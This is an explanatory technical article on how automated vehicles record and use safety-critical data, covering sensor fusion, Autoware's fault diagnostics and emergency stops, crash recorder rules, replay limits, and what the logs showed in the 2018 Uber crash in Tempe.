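# Safety-critical data in automated vehicles: how it guides driving and fault diagnosis, and what must be recorded to reconstruct a crash

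## How an automated vehicle senses, decides and keeps records

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which computers do some or all of the driving. Cameras, radar and other sensors measure the surroundings many times a second. Software turns the measurements into a description of the road and the people on it, works out a path, and sends commands to the brakes, motor and steering. The measurements and status messages that pass between these parts are the vehicle's telemetry. Diagnostic software checks the same telemetry for faults, and a recorder saves a small part of it in case of a crash.

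After a self-driving vehicle crashes, there may be nobody who can tell investigators what happened, and the driving system's data could be the only direct record of the collision. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from an engineering body that writes many of the car industry's standards, gives this as the reason for standardising what such a system records.

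### Automated driving and partial automation

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The important boundary for crash evidence is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, partial automation, the system steers and controls speed while a human must watch the road and be ready to act. From Level 3 upward, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task while engaged. A human must still take over at Level 3 when the system issues a takeover request, but at Levels 4 and 5 the system must reach a safe state by itself.

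The level of automation applies to the feature engaged at a given moment, and one car may offer several features at different levels. An investigator who knows the model of car therefore still needs the times at which each feature went on and off. The system's design determines the human's role, regardless of how the human behaves. In SAE's example, someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it intervenes only for a moment. Sudden braking in a crash record may therefore come from the human, the driving automation, or an emergency system that would have acted whichever of them was driving.

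### From a pedestrian to a brake command

Suppose an ADS is driving a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and a pedestrian walks toward the kerb 40 m ahead. A camera captures the person's shape and colour but does not measure distance directly. A lidar fires laser pulses and times their reflections, so the pedestrian appears as a small cluster of points at known distances. A radar also measures distance, using radio waves, and the shift in their frequency shows how fast the target is approaching or receding.

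Some radars interpret their own measurements before passing them on. *ContinentalArs548Object* is the message format for one such radar in ROS, a widely used set of open-source robotics software. For each object, it has fields for position and velocity, the uncertainty of both, and a score from 0 to 100 for the probability that the object exists. Eight more scores on the same scale give the probability that the object is a car, truck, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian, animal or hazard, or that its type is unknown.

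Sensor fusion combines the measurements into one estimate of the surroundings, and much of the difficulty is in timing. On the vehicle in *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (2025), the lidars rotate ten times a second, the cameras take ten images a second with exposures of 5 to 15 milliseconds, and the radars run on their own schedules. The timestamps also follow different conventions. A lidar sweep carries the time of its last point, when its first point is already a tenth of a second old, while an image carries the time its first line stops exposing. The car in the example moves 1.4 m in a tenth of a second, so the software first shifts every lidar and radar point to its position at the camera's timestamp.

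Pairing each lidar sweep with the camera image closest in time is a cruder method. *CATS-V2V* (2025), a dataset from vehicles that share their sensor data, found it inadequate because the lidar measures each direction at a slightly different time. Its cameras run at three times the lidar rate, and it matches each image to the part of the sweep within that camera's view, then corrects the points for motion. Without a correction like this, a pedestrian's lidar points can land beside the pedestrian in the image.

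The software then links detections from one moment to the next into a track. According to the Autoware Foundation's documentation, each tracked object in Autoware, an open-source driving system, has a unique identifier, a probability that it exists, a class with a confidence level, a position, a speed, an acceleration, a shape and one or more predicted paths. An older Autoware Foundation message format, which carries objects from perception to planning, allows up to ten predicted paths per object, each with its own confidence level and up to 100 positions at a fixed time step. The ROS Index entry for the current package, *autoware_perception_msgs*, puts class probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1.

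For the person at the kerb, such a message might hold "pedestrian, 0.8", a position 3 m to the right of the car's path, a speed of 1.4 m/s toward the road, and two predicted paths: crossing (0.7) and stopping at the kerb (0.3). The planning software compares these with the paths open to the car. On the crossing path, the pedestrian reaches the car's path in about 2.1 seconds and the car covers the 40 m in 2.9 seconds, so the planner has to slow the car. Stopping from speed *v* within distance *d* requires a steady deceleration of *v*²/2*d*, here 2.4 m/s², which is gentle braking. If the crossing path had appeared two seconds later, only 12 m would have remained, and the car would have needed 7.9 m/s², close to what tyres can deliver on dry asphalt. The outcome therefore depends on when the system detected the pedestrian and when the predicted path first crossed the car's own, and a record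 that confirms only the detection omits both times.

Control software converts the planned path and speed into steering and braking commands. The actuators carry them out, and the vehicle sends back measurements of what it is doing. For example, the Autoware messages that ROS Index lists include separate reports of velocity and of the angle of the steered tyres. Commands and reports are easy to confuse in a crash record, and investigators need both. If the software commanded braking and the speed did not fall, the fault is in the brakes or the connection to them. Investigators cannot establish this from the speed record alone, because the speed might also not have fallen if the software never sent the command.

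Diagnostic software reads this same stream at every stage. It can check whether a sensor's messages arrive on time, whether an image is sharp, whether lidar and camera place the same wall in the same spot, and whether the tyres follow the steering command. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) catalogues faults in outward-looking sensors, including condensation, broken lenses, sensors shifted out of alignment, and timestamps that have drifted apart. Some faults make each other worse. A cracked lens lets in moisture, and the crack and condensation together scatter light in complicated ways. Radar frames that are out of sync can combine with delayed echoes to duplicate a target, so that one pedestrian appears as two.

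When a check fails, the ADS may continue on its remaining sensors or begin a fallback. In a fallback, it hands control to a human or brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. A fault that no check detects produces no fault message, so investigators can find it only by examining the sensor data, if those data were kept.

### Buffer, trigger and copy

Because nobody knows in advance which seconds of a drive will matter, a crash recorder holds the latest few seconds of data in a buffer, overwriting the oldest data with the newest. It saves a permanent copy only when an event such as a crash occurs.

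*Event Data Recorders* (2023), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's regulation on crash recorders, distinguishes between capturing and recording data. A recorder "captures" data in volatile memory, which it continuously updates and which loses its contents when the power fails, and "records" data by saving them in non-volatile memory, which keeps them. It saves data when the vehicle's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset fires. In recorders that run continuously, a much smaller change in speed, 0.8 km/h within 20 milliseconds, marks "time zero", the point from which times before and after are measured.

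NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), an amendment to the regulation, describes the usual hardware. The recorder holds data in a buffer in working memory, sized for one crash record, and copies it to a chip that retains data without power. Because a crash may cut off the main battery, one or more capacitors store enough energy to finish copying.

This arrangement works well for collisions between vehicles but poorly for the pedestrian collision in the example. A car of 1,800 kg that strikes a person of 75 kg at 50 km/h, and carries the person along, loses about 2 km/h. Very hard braking, at 1 g, takes off another 5.3 km/h in 150 milliseconds. The total, about 7.3 km/h, is below the 8 km/h threshold, so a fatal collision could leave no permanent record unless an airbag or other restraint fires. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a project summary from the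 British transport consultancy TRL, warn that conventional crash recorders may miss collisions with pedestrians and cyclists.

### Four kinds of record

NHTSA regulates the event data recorder (EDR), which is usually part of the airbag control module. It stores a few seconds of vehicle motion and driver input as time-series data, meaning values sampled repeatedly over an interval. *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM* (2026) reproduces one such record, from the memory chip of a severely damaged module. Five seconds before the collision, the car was travelling at 54 km/h with the brake off and the steering angle at 62 degrees to the left. Half a second later, the brake was on. By 3.5 seconds before the collision, the speed was down to 43 km/h and the steering was almost straight. The investigators concluded that the driver had probably perceived a hazard, which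 is a reasonable inference from the braking and steering, but the EDR had no means of recording what the hazard was.

The inference is less reliable when an ADS is driving. NHTSA's definition of event data excludes audio and video, and several fields are defined by a human driver's actions. "Service brake" is the state of a device that detects whether someone is pressing the brake pedal, and "engine throttle" is the acceleration the driver requests with the accelerator pedal. If an ADS brakes electronically without moving the pedal, a recorder that follows the definition literally could show the brake as off while the car slows down.

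EDRs are comparatively open. Manufacturers must make a download tool commercially available, so investigators do not depend on the manufacturer to read the data. In the United States, the data belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and others may access them only under listed exceptions, according to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026).

A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records what the automation did. Its basic unit is the event flag, a single time-stamped entry. The flags that Chen and Hynd describe include those for whether the ADS was in control, a request that the human take over, an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision and a severe system failure. Sources differ on how much else a DSSAD should record. NHTSA contrasts the EDR's time series with the DSSAD's flags. UNECE, the United Nations body that hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules, has a newer,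 broader conception. In its *DSSAD guidance document*, a DSSAD also saves time series around a trigger such as a collision, including vehicle dynamics and sensor information. An investigator who has only flags may be able to establish that the ADS was driving when it hit someone, but not why the collision happened.

Under UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, DSSAD data may be stored on the vehicle or elsewhere but must be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, so access should not depend on the manufacturer's private software. The vehicle's display must also be able to show when the feature was switched on and off. The UN adopted its regulation on automated driving systems, No. 185, in June 2026 (UNECE, 2026). SAE's data logger has a similar purpose to the DSSAD's time series and is meant for use alongside an EDR. It covers five seconds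 before the event and, for impact and rollover sensors, up to 250 milliseconds after it. SAE International saw no evidence that a longer pre-event recording would change any crash analysis, but NHTSA later disagreed and chose 20 seconds for the EDR.

The full engineering log is the developer's own record and by far the most detailed. It can contain raw images and lidar points, every tracked object with its probabilities, the paths that the planner considered, the commands and the diagnostic messages. Engineers can use it to replay the drive and see how the pedestrian's class and predicted path changed from one moment to the next. But the developer decides what goes into it and how long to keep it, and outsiders usually need the developer's cooperation and software to interpret it. Test vehicles and robotaxis are more likely than privately owned cars to have one.

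Telematics is the wireless sending of vehicle data to the manufacturer or operator. The company may receive anything from a location and a few fault codes to video clips and extracts from the engineering log. These data are especially useful to investigators because they survive even if fire destroys the vehicle. However, a lost connection can leave gaps, and a message's arrival time may differ from the time of the measurement it contains. Because the data are stored on the company's servers, owners and investigators generally have to obtain them from the company, by request or by legal order.

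### Sampling rates and clock errors

Each of these records consists of samples, and the vehicle keeps moving between them. The sampling rate, in hertz (Hz), is the number of samples per second. At 72 mph (32.2 m/s), a vehicle travels a considerable distance even in a short time.

| Source of uncertainty | Time | Distance at 72 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between samples at 2 Hz | 0.5 s | 16.1 m |
| Gap between samples at 10 Hz | 0.1 s | 3.2 m |
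| Clock error of a tenth of a second | 0.1 s | 3.2 m |
| Clock error of 20 milliseconds | 0.02 s | 0.6 m |

Speed changes fairly smoothly, so an investigator who knows it at both ends of the interval can estimate the values between and locate the car to within less than the 16 m gap. But a brake press that lasts under 0.3 seconds, or a quick swerve and counter-swerve, may not appear in a 2 Hz record. NHTSA gave such lost inputs as a reason for raising the EDR's rate from 2 Hz to 10 Hz, a change that manufacturers must phase in from September 2028.

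A higher sampling rate does not by itself make the timing of the samples more accurate. NHTSA points out that the EDR does not synchronise the values in one row of its table, so the speed and the brake status may come from slightly different instants. The regulation also allows a wide tolerance between the pre-crash samples and time zero. A value labelled "one second before" may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself, and at 72 mph a car covers 35 m in that time. The 2024 amendment increased the sampling rate fivefold but did not change the tolerance.

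Clock errors do the most harm when investigators combine records. If one clock is half a second ahead, the events in its own record still appear in the right order. But suppose the automation's status flags are timed by that clock and the driver's inputs by an accurate one. If the driver brakes 0.3 seconds after the automation switches off, the combined record will show the braking 0.2 seconds before the switch-off, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the braking ended the automation.

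Engineers can keep clocks much closer than this. For *V2U4Real* (2026), a dataset that pairs sensors on a car with sensors on a drone, researchers set all the onboard computers to GPS time. They then synchronised the lidars and cameras using an electrical pulse once a second and the Precision Time Protocol, which lets devices on a network agree on the time. Sensors on the two machines stayed within 20 milliseconds of each other. When records don't share a clock, investigators have to line them up using an event that appears in all of them, most obviously the jolt of the impact, and the alignment can be no more precise than the coarsest record.

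### The questions a reconstruction must answer

Balcombe (2021), in slides for the International Telecommunication Union, proposed judging an ADS after an event by asking whether it understood the hazards, whether it successfully carried out the action that would reduce the risk, and whether its behaviour created danger. Chen and Hynd also want the record to settle who was in control, because in Great Britain legal liability can pass from the person in the vehicle to the company behind the ADS. To trace a failure to a particular step between sensor and brake, investigators need to divide the matter more finely:

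1. Who was in control? The answer requires the times at which each automated feature went on and off, any takeover requests, and the human's own inputs. With partial automation it also requires evidence of whether the human was watching the road, for example from a driver monitoring system.
2. What did the system detect? Investigators need the tracked objects with their classes, positions, speeds and confidence levels, and the time at which each first appeared. Raw sensor data let them check whether those objects matched the actual scene.
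3. What did the system decide? This calls for the predicted paths of other road users and the path that the planner chose for the vehicle. EDRs hold neither.
4. What did the system command? The steering, braking and acceleration commands belong here, with the source of each, since a human, an ADS and an emergency braking system can all apply the same brakes.
5. What did the vehicle do? Measured speed, steering angle and acceleration supply the answer, and this is the question that an EDR serves best.
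6. What was faulty? Diagnostic messages cover the faults that the vehicle caught. For the others, investigators have to compare the sensor data with the scene, and the commands with the vehicle's movement.

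## How Autoware diagnoses its own faults

How a diagnostic check leads to braking differs between driving systems, and companies seldom publish how theirs works. Autoware, open-source software for an ADS, is an exception. Version 2.0.0 plans with hand-written rules by default. Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* offers a learned planner as an option and includes a selector meant to compare candidate trajectories from several planners, but the selector does not run yet.

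### From lidar to brakes

Autoware consists of many small programs, which ROS calls nodes. A node publishes messages on a named channel, called a topic, and any other node can subscribe to that topic. This makes monitoring easy, since a fault monitor or recorder can subscribe to the same topics as the planner. The drawback is that the publishing node gets no confirmation that downstream nodes used its message.

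Autoware's *Node diagram* shows the main stages. Sensing software merges data from all the lidars into one point cloud. Localisation software matches the cloud against a stored map and combines the result with inertial and speed measurements to estimate the car's position and motion. Perception software also uses the cloud, along with camera images and, in some configurations, radar.

Two of the outputs in Autoware's *Perception* can contain the same pedestrian. The object list gives the person a class, a shape and predicted paths. The obstacle cloud contains the lidar points that are not ground, with no class or speed. If the object detector misses the pedestrian, the planner may still have a cluster of points to stop for. An investigator who has only the object list could wrongly conclude that the car had no sign of anyone ahead.

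Planning software turns these inputs into a trajectory, a series of positions with a speed and an acceleration at each. A validator checks the trajectory before it reaches the control software, which sends commands to the vehicle through a gate. The gate also accepts emergency commands from the fallback software. According to Autoware's *Planning*, the planning modules also publish messages called planning factors, which give the reasons for stopping, slowing, shifting or turning the vehicle. Planning factors take up little space compared with images or lidar points, and few other data are as directly relevant to the system's decisions.

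### Detecting missing and late messages

Components report their health in a standard ROS message. A forum post, *Why we did not extend /diagnostics?*, lists its fields: a level (OK, WARN, ERROR or STALE), the name of the component or test, a description, a hardware identifier and a set of values. ROS's developers designed the message for people to read. Under Open Robotics' *REP 0107*, the ROS convention for diagnostics, it informs an operator but does not halt the robot, so an unsafe condition needs a separate mechanism. Autoware builds that mechanism on the same messages, so their timing affects how far a faulty car travels. The usual ROS tool publishes them once a second by default, and a car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) covers 15 m in that time.

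A crashed node cannot report its own failure, so Autoware also monitors the messages that nodes publish. Its *topic state monitor* subscribes to a topic and reports an error if no message has ever arrived, if messages have stopped for longer than a timeout, or if their rate has dropped too far. The default timeout is 1.0 s. The default rate limits are 0.5 Hz for a warning and 0.1 Hz for an error, so a 10 Hz lidar that slowed to 2 Hz would still count as healthy. Engineers can set limits for each topic, and would need stricter ones for a lidar.

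This kind of monitor tests only whether a message reached the monitor, and the planner might not have received it. Akamine (2026), in *refactor(component_state_monitor): replace topic state monitor by behavior path planner timeout*, proposed removing six of the monitors, including those for objects, obstacle points and traffic signals, because the planner checks for timeouts on its own inputs. The planner's check is more relevant to safety because it covers the message's whole path to the planner. But the change also lists the error under the planner in the diagnostics, where previously each topic had its own entry, so anyone reading such a log needs to know which version of the software the car was running.

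One missing message often causes others. Autoware's *Trajectory Selector*, for example, publishes nothing if the object list, the map or the car's own motion is unavailable. The errors can then appear in a misleading order. Suppose a lidar stops, and its monitor has a timeout of 1.0 s while the object list's monitor has a timeout of 0.3 s. Perception loses its input and stops publishing almost immediately. The object list's error will appear more than half a second before the lidar's, even though the lidar failed first. Investigators can recover the true order by comparing the times of the last message on each topic.

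Messages can also arrive steadily but late. Autoware's *pipeline_latency_monitor* adds up the delay from sensor data to control command. It starts with the latest measurement from the final step and works backward. For each earlier step, it chooses a measurement that ended before the next step began. The total is accurate only if all the steps share a clock and run one after another. By default, the monitor issues a warning when the total exceeds 1,000 milliseconds, and it never raises an error.

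Delays in a benchmark were far below that threshold. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) measured the delay from two simulated lidars, publishing at 10 Hz, to the node that estimates collisions. With the standard ROS 2 scheduler, every run finished within 100 milliseconds. Changing only the order in which the processor ran tasks brought the worst case below 25 milliseconds, a 63% improvement. The benchmark is a simplified imitation of Autoware, so it is better evidence about scheduling than about the delay in a real car.

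Individual tasks can also take much longer than their average. The *caret report* from TIER IV, a Japanese company that develops Autoware, gives processing times from a run on recorded data in December 2022. One localisation task, due every 20 milliseconds, took 0.8 milliseconds on average and 8.7 at worst. Autoware's *Architecture design* treats low delay as desirable and predictable delay as essential, because engineers can guarantee that a task meets its deadline only if they know how long it may take. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) surveys the tools for this, including TILDE, which tracks the age of the data behind each message and detects missed deadlines while the car is running. The survey concludes that no combination of existing methods can fully guarantee the safety of a whole driving system.

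None of these studies measures diagnostic coverage, the share of real faults that the checks catch. Timing checks can miss bad data, since a camera with a dirty lens can send useless images on schedule.

### The diagnostic graph

A failed sensor affects only the functions that depend on it. Autoware's *diagnostic_graph_aggregator* represents these dependencies as a set of fault trees, one for each way of operating the car. A fault tree breaks a failure down into the smaller failures that could cause it. Each unit in the tree has a rule for combining the reports below it. An AND unit is healthy only if everything below it is healthy. An OR unit needs only one healthy input, so it can represent a component with a backup.

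In the example in Autoware's *Diagnostics*, autonomous mode depends on perception, localisation and the vehicle. Perception depends on the camera and the lidar, and localisation depends on the lidar and an inertial sensor. Emergency mode depends only on the vehicle. When the camera fails, the error spreads to perception and then to autonomous mode, but localisation and emergency mode are unaffected. A lidar failure would put both perception and localisation into error, because they share that sensor.

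According to Autoware's *Operation mode*, autonomous mode is available in the standard configuration only when the diagnostics for the map, localisation, planning, perception, control, vehicle and system are all OK.

*Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a similar graph on automated shuttles. The framework combines checks on message rate and delay with a check on the content of the localisation output. If any module in a group reports an error, the whole group goes into error. In one test without dependency analysis, a single fault caused errors in several modules and the groups above them. Such a list of errors doesn't show where the failure began, so engineers need the dependencies to trace it back.

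To save bandwidth, Autoware publishes the names and links in its diagnostic graph once, then repeatedly sends only the error levels, as a list in the same order. A recorder that starts late, or that keeps only the last half-minute, may save a list of levels with nothing to identify them. Investigators would then need the configuration file from that particular car.

Autoware can also latch an error that lasts longer than a set time, keeping the unit in error until someone resets it, even after the fault has gone. In the documentation's example, with a latch time of one second, a half-second fault clears by itself. A later fault, from 4.0 to 5.5 s, latches at 5.0 s, and the unit stays in error until a reset at 10.0 s. Autoware publishes the unlatched level separately. Without it, a recording would show a fault at 9.0 s even though the fault ended at 5.5 s.

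Even a complete diagnostic record identifies only the check that failed, which may have little to do with the danger. For example, in San Francisco in 2023, a fault diagnostic finally stopped a Cruise vehicle that was dragging a pedestrian.

### Choosing a stop

The aggregator publishes a message showing which operating modes and fallbacks are available. Autoware's *mrm_handler* reads this message and selects a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a minimal risk condition. The handler runs ten times a second. If no availability message arrives for more than 0.5 s, it triggers an emergency stop. This protects against a failure of the diagnostic software itself.

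Autoware's *Fail-safe* defines three manoeuvres. In a comfortable stop, the car brakes quickly but gently enough for its passengers. In an emergency stop, it brakes as hard as possible. It can also pull over, but the standard launch configuration turns this off. A comfortable stop can become an emergency stop if the situation gets worse, but by default an emergency stop cannot become a comfortable one. Autoware's design also includes asking a human to take over, but the default software cannot yet do this. With the standard settings, the car therefore responds to a serious fault by stopping roughly where it is.

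The settings are part of the evidence because they can differ from the documented defaults. The handler leaves the comfortable stop off by default, but the standard launch configuration turns it on. An investigator who relied on the handler's documentation would expect an emergency stop when the car was set up to make a comfortable one. Some manoeuvres run inside the normal planner and others in separate modules. Those that need the planner cannot run when it has failed.

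Another driving system avoids that dependence by preparing its emergency stop in advance. In *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025), the planner calculates an emergency trajectory alongside every normal one, so the car always has a recent one to follow. If critical software or sensors fail, a last-resort mode applies maximum brake pressure and steers straight. The developers had to rely on this mode when localisation failed during a real-world test. Modules stopped publishing, and the system's watchdog first had to combine their separate diagnostics into one report, which delayed the response. The car then braked with a requested pressure of more than 40 bar. Autoware also combines its reports before the handler acts, so its response could be delayed in the same way.

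When a manoeuvre ends well, Autoware reports that it succeeded and that the vehicle is in a safe condition. But *Automated vehicles* (2026), a study of what should happen after such a stop, points out that a car on the shoulder can become unsafe as the traffic around it changes. The operator responsible may have to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable place and moving it at an unacceptable risk. A "succeeded" entry in a log is good evidence that the car completed its manoeuvre, but investigators need other data to judge whether the stopping place was safe.

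### How much time a fault allows

ISO 26262, the main international standard on the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The system must detect the fault and complete its response within this interval.

Suppose a 10 Hz lidar stops sending data on a car travelling at 15 m/s, and the software waits 0.3 s for three missed messages, then needs another 0.2 s to choose a fallback and apply the brakes. The car would cover 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m before it began to slow. Braking at 2.5 m/s² would then take 15² / (2 × 2.5) = 45 m, so the car would stop 52.5 m from where it was when the last lidar message arrived.

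Whether this response is quick enough depends on how much clear road is ahead. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s and the lidar data stop when a stationary obstacle that only the lidar could detect is 60 m away. The car would reach the obstacle in 4 s without braking. It needs 45 m to stop, so it must start braking within the first 15 m, or 1.0 s. The response in the example takes half of that time. For a clear distance *D*, speed *v* and deceleration *a*, the time available before braking must start is *D*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*).

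With Autoware's default timeout of 1.0 s instead of 0.3 s, braking would begin after 1.2 s and the car would need 63 m to stop. It would hit the obstacle at about 3.9 m/s (14 km/h). Even after the longer delay, an emergency stop at 6 m/s² would stop the car within 37 m and avoid the obstacle, but it would make a collision from behind more likely. Engineers therefore need to consider which stop will follow the timeout when they choose its length.

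Several of Autoware's default settings contribute to the total delay:

| Setting | Default | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout on a monitored topic | 1.0 s | 15 m |
| Interval between the topic monitor's checks | 0.1 s | 1.5 m |
| Interval between the fallback handler's checks | 0.1 s | 1.5 m |
| Wait for a missing availability message | 0.5 s | 7.5 m |

The available time shrinks rapidly as speed rises. With the same obstacle at 60 m and the same gentle braking, it falls from 4.0 s at 10 m/s to 0.13 s at 17 m/s. A design note by TIER IV gives each path through the software a deadline that does not change with the car's speed, so the deadline must be short enough for the most demanding conditions in which the car may operate.

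### Logging and replay

The standard ROS recording tool is rosbag. As *Distributed Simulation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2017) explains, it creates a node that subscribes to some or all topics and writes their messages to a file called a bag. Another node replays the file by publishing the messages again with their original timing.

A rosbag recording of topics can miss important exchanges, because ROS nodes also communicate through services, in which one node sends a request and another replies. tomato-ros' *autoware interfaces*, a translated copy of Autoware's guidelines, recommends rosbag for topics and a separate text logger for services. The fallback handler uses a service to command an emergency stop. A recording of topics could therefore include the handler's change of state and the car's braking but omit the command that connects them.

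Investigators can read the outputs recorded in a bag, such as the object list and the trajectory, to see what the car published. They can also run Autoware again on the recorded sensor data. Rerunning it helps test explanations, such as whether the car would have stopped if the lidar had kept working, but its new decisions may differ from the original ones even when the inputs are unchanged.

Timing is the most common reason a replay differs from the original drive. According to Autoware's *Task scheduling*, many nodes run at fixed intervals and take the newest message available. Suppose the planner runs every 100 milliseconds, and on the road an object list arrived 2 milliseconds before it ran. If the list arrives 3 milliseconds later in the replay, the planner will use the previous list instead. If a pedestrian first appears in the newer list, the replayed car will begin braking one cycle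 late, after travelling another 1.5 m at 15 m/s. *Work-in-Progress* (2025) describes another source of variation, in which Autoware nodes combine messages from several topics by approximately matching their timestamps.

Small differences in timing can also change the order in which ROS 2 runs its tasks. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) reviews earlier research that found dangerous out-of-order sequences and badly aligned data in a previous generation of Autoware. A different order can change the decision when the situation is close to a threshold, as it often is just before a crash.

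The software may also have changed, and to repeat a run, investigators need the same code, settings, map and neural networks that the car had. Autoware converts the learned planner to suit the computer's graphics processor when it first starts, so the converted network on an investigator's workstation may round numbers differently from the one in the car. The planner is also a diffusion model, a type that commonly starts from random numbers. Unless the log contains those numbers or the seed that generated them, a repeat run may produce a different trajectory.

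Finally, the recorder may not have received the same inputs as the planner, because each subscribes separately and a message can reach one but not the other. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes CARET, a tool that detects messages that never reach their destination. Researchers have used it on Autoware, but such a tool only helps if engineers are running it during the drive. Even with a perfect recording, if the replayed software brakes earlier than the original did, the recorded sensor data will still show the view from a car that kept going.

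*RSLCPP* (Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that makes replay much more repeatable by running ROS 2 nodes in a fixed order, usually with no change to their code. The library gave identical results on different processors in a synthetic benchmark and with a real robotics system. According to *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, the method works only for systems with a single executor, the ROS component that starts tasks.

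Repeatability is useful for testing a software change, because any difference in the result must come from the change. It is less useful to a crash investigator, because the fixed order of tasks in a replay may differ from the order on the road, and a replay can produce the same wrong result every time. It is safer to save the object lists, trajectories, planning factors and commands at the time of the crash, and to use replay to test explanations of them.

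## What the log showed in the Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a 2017 Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own ADS, designed to drive by itself on mapped routes. Because the system was still in development, a human operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The ADS had been driving for 19 minutes when the SUV hit Herzberg.

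The fullest account is the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is a US agency that investigates accidents but does not assign blame. Uber gave NTSB investigators data from the whole trip and, at their request, a playback of the sensor data from before the crash. Volvo's factory-fitted modules also recorded 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, and their speed and motion values agreed with Uber's. Investigators had only Uber's data, and Uber's explanation of it, for the object classes and predicted paths.

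### The last six seconds

The SUV was in the right-hand through lane, and Herzberg was walking toward it from the median on its left. In the table, "other" is the software's class for an unknown object, and "static" means the software predicted that the object would stay where it was.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Object class | Predicted path | System action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Detects her for the first time and estimates her speed |
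| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static | Treats her as a new object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | Discards her tracking history |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | Continues |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and left lane | Discards the history at each change |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | Discards the history |
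| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | Continues |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's path | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Finds that steering will no longer work; begins a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Ends the delay, sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Disengages as the operator takes the steering wheel |
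| 0 | 39 | – | – | Impact |

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it did not place her even partly in the SUV's path until 1.5 seconds before impact, or fully in it until 1.2 seconds before. The SUV travelled about 80 m between the first detection and the 1.5-second mark. The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a record containing only fault messages would have been empty.

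Investigators needed the history of how the system had classified the pedestrian. If a recorder had saved only the objects present when the emergency began, its data would have listed a bicycle in the SUV's lane, and investigators might have concluded that the system had detected her too late.

Even with the full log, investigators needed time to explain the crash. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, from May 2018, described how the system's classification of the pedestrian changed, but mentioned neither the discarded tracking history nor the one-second delay. It also said the system was not designed to alert the operator, whereas the final report includes an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The text of the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the investigation's public docket, gives the pedestrian's first classification as "other", but the report's table gives it as "vehicle". The text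 may be describing the first lidar detection and the table the earlier radar one.

### How the software missed the crossing

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and from a goal that depended on its class. The software usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", and ignored such an object unless it was directly in the SUV's path. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

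Those positions were enough to predict the crossing. According to the NTSB, Herzberg was about 3 m from the median 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she was about 6 m from the median and had just entered the left through lane, so she was moving at roughly 1.8 m/s. At that speed, she would have crossed the 4.1 m lane in another 2.3 seconds and reached the SUV's lane about 1.6 seconds before impact. The log shows her partly in that lane 1.5 seconds before impact.

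From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software consistently classified the pedestrian as a bicycle, which gave it about a second of continuous history. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, so the discarded history does not fully explain the error. The assumption that bicycles follow lanes seems to have outweighed her sideways movement. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed and to include crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals.

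The log is less useful for explaining why the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. In one passage, the NTSB says this was because there was no crosswalk and the system was not designed to account for jaywalking. Elsewhere, it says the system could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not predict that they would cross. The log records the sequence of classes the classifier assigned, but explaining them would require testing the classifier itself.

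### The one-second delay

The plan to steer right, made 1.5 seconds before impact, depended on Herzberg standing still. She was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked. The software then treated the situation as an emergency, which Uber defined as one requiring deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk (the rate of change of deceleration) above 5 m/s³.

In an emergency, the software began what Uber called action suppression. For one second, or until the operator took over, it held back braking while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this began. If braking within the limits could still prevent a collision after that second, the ADS braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the vehicle gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

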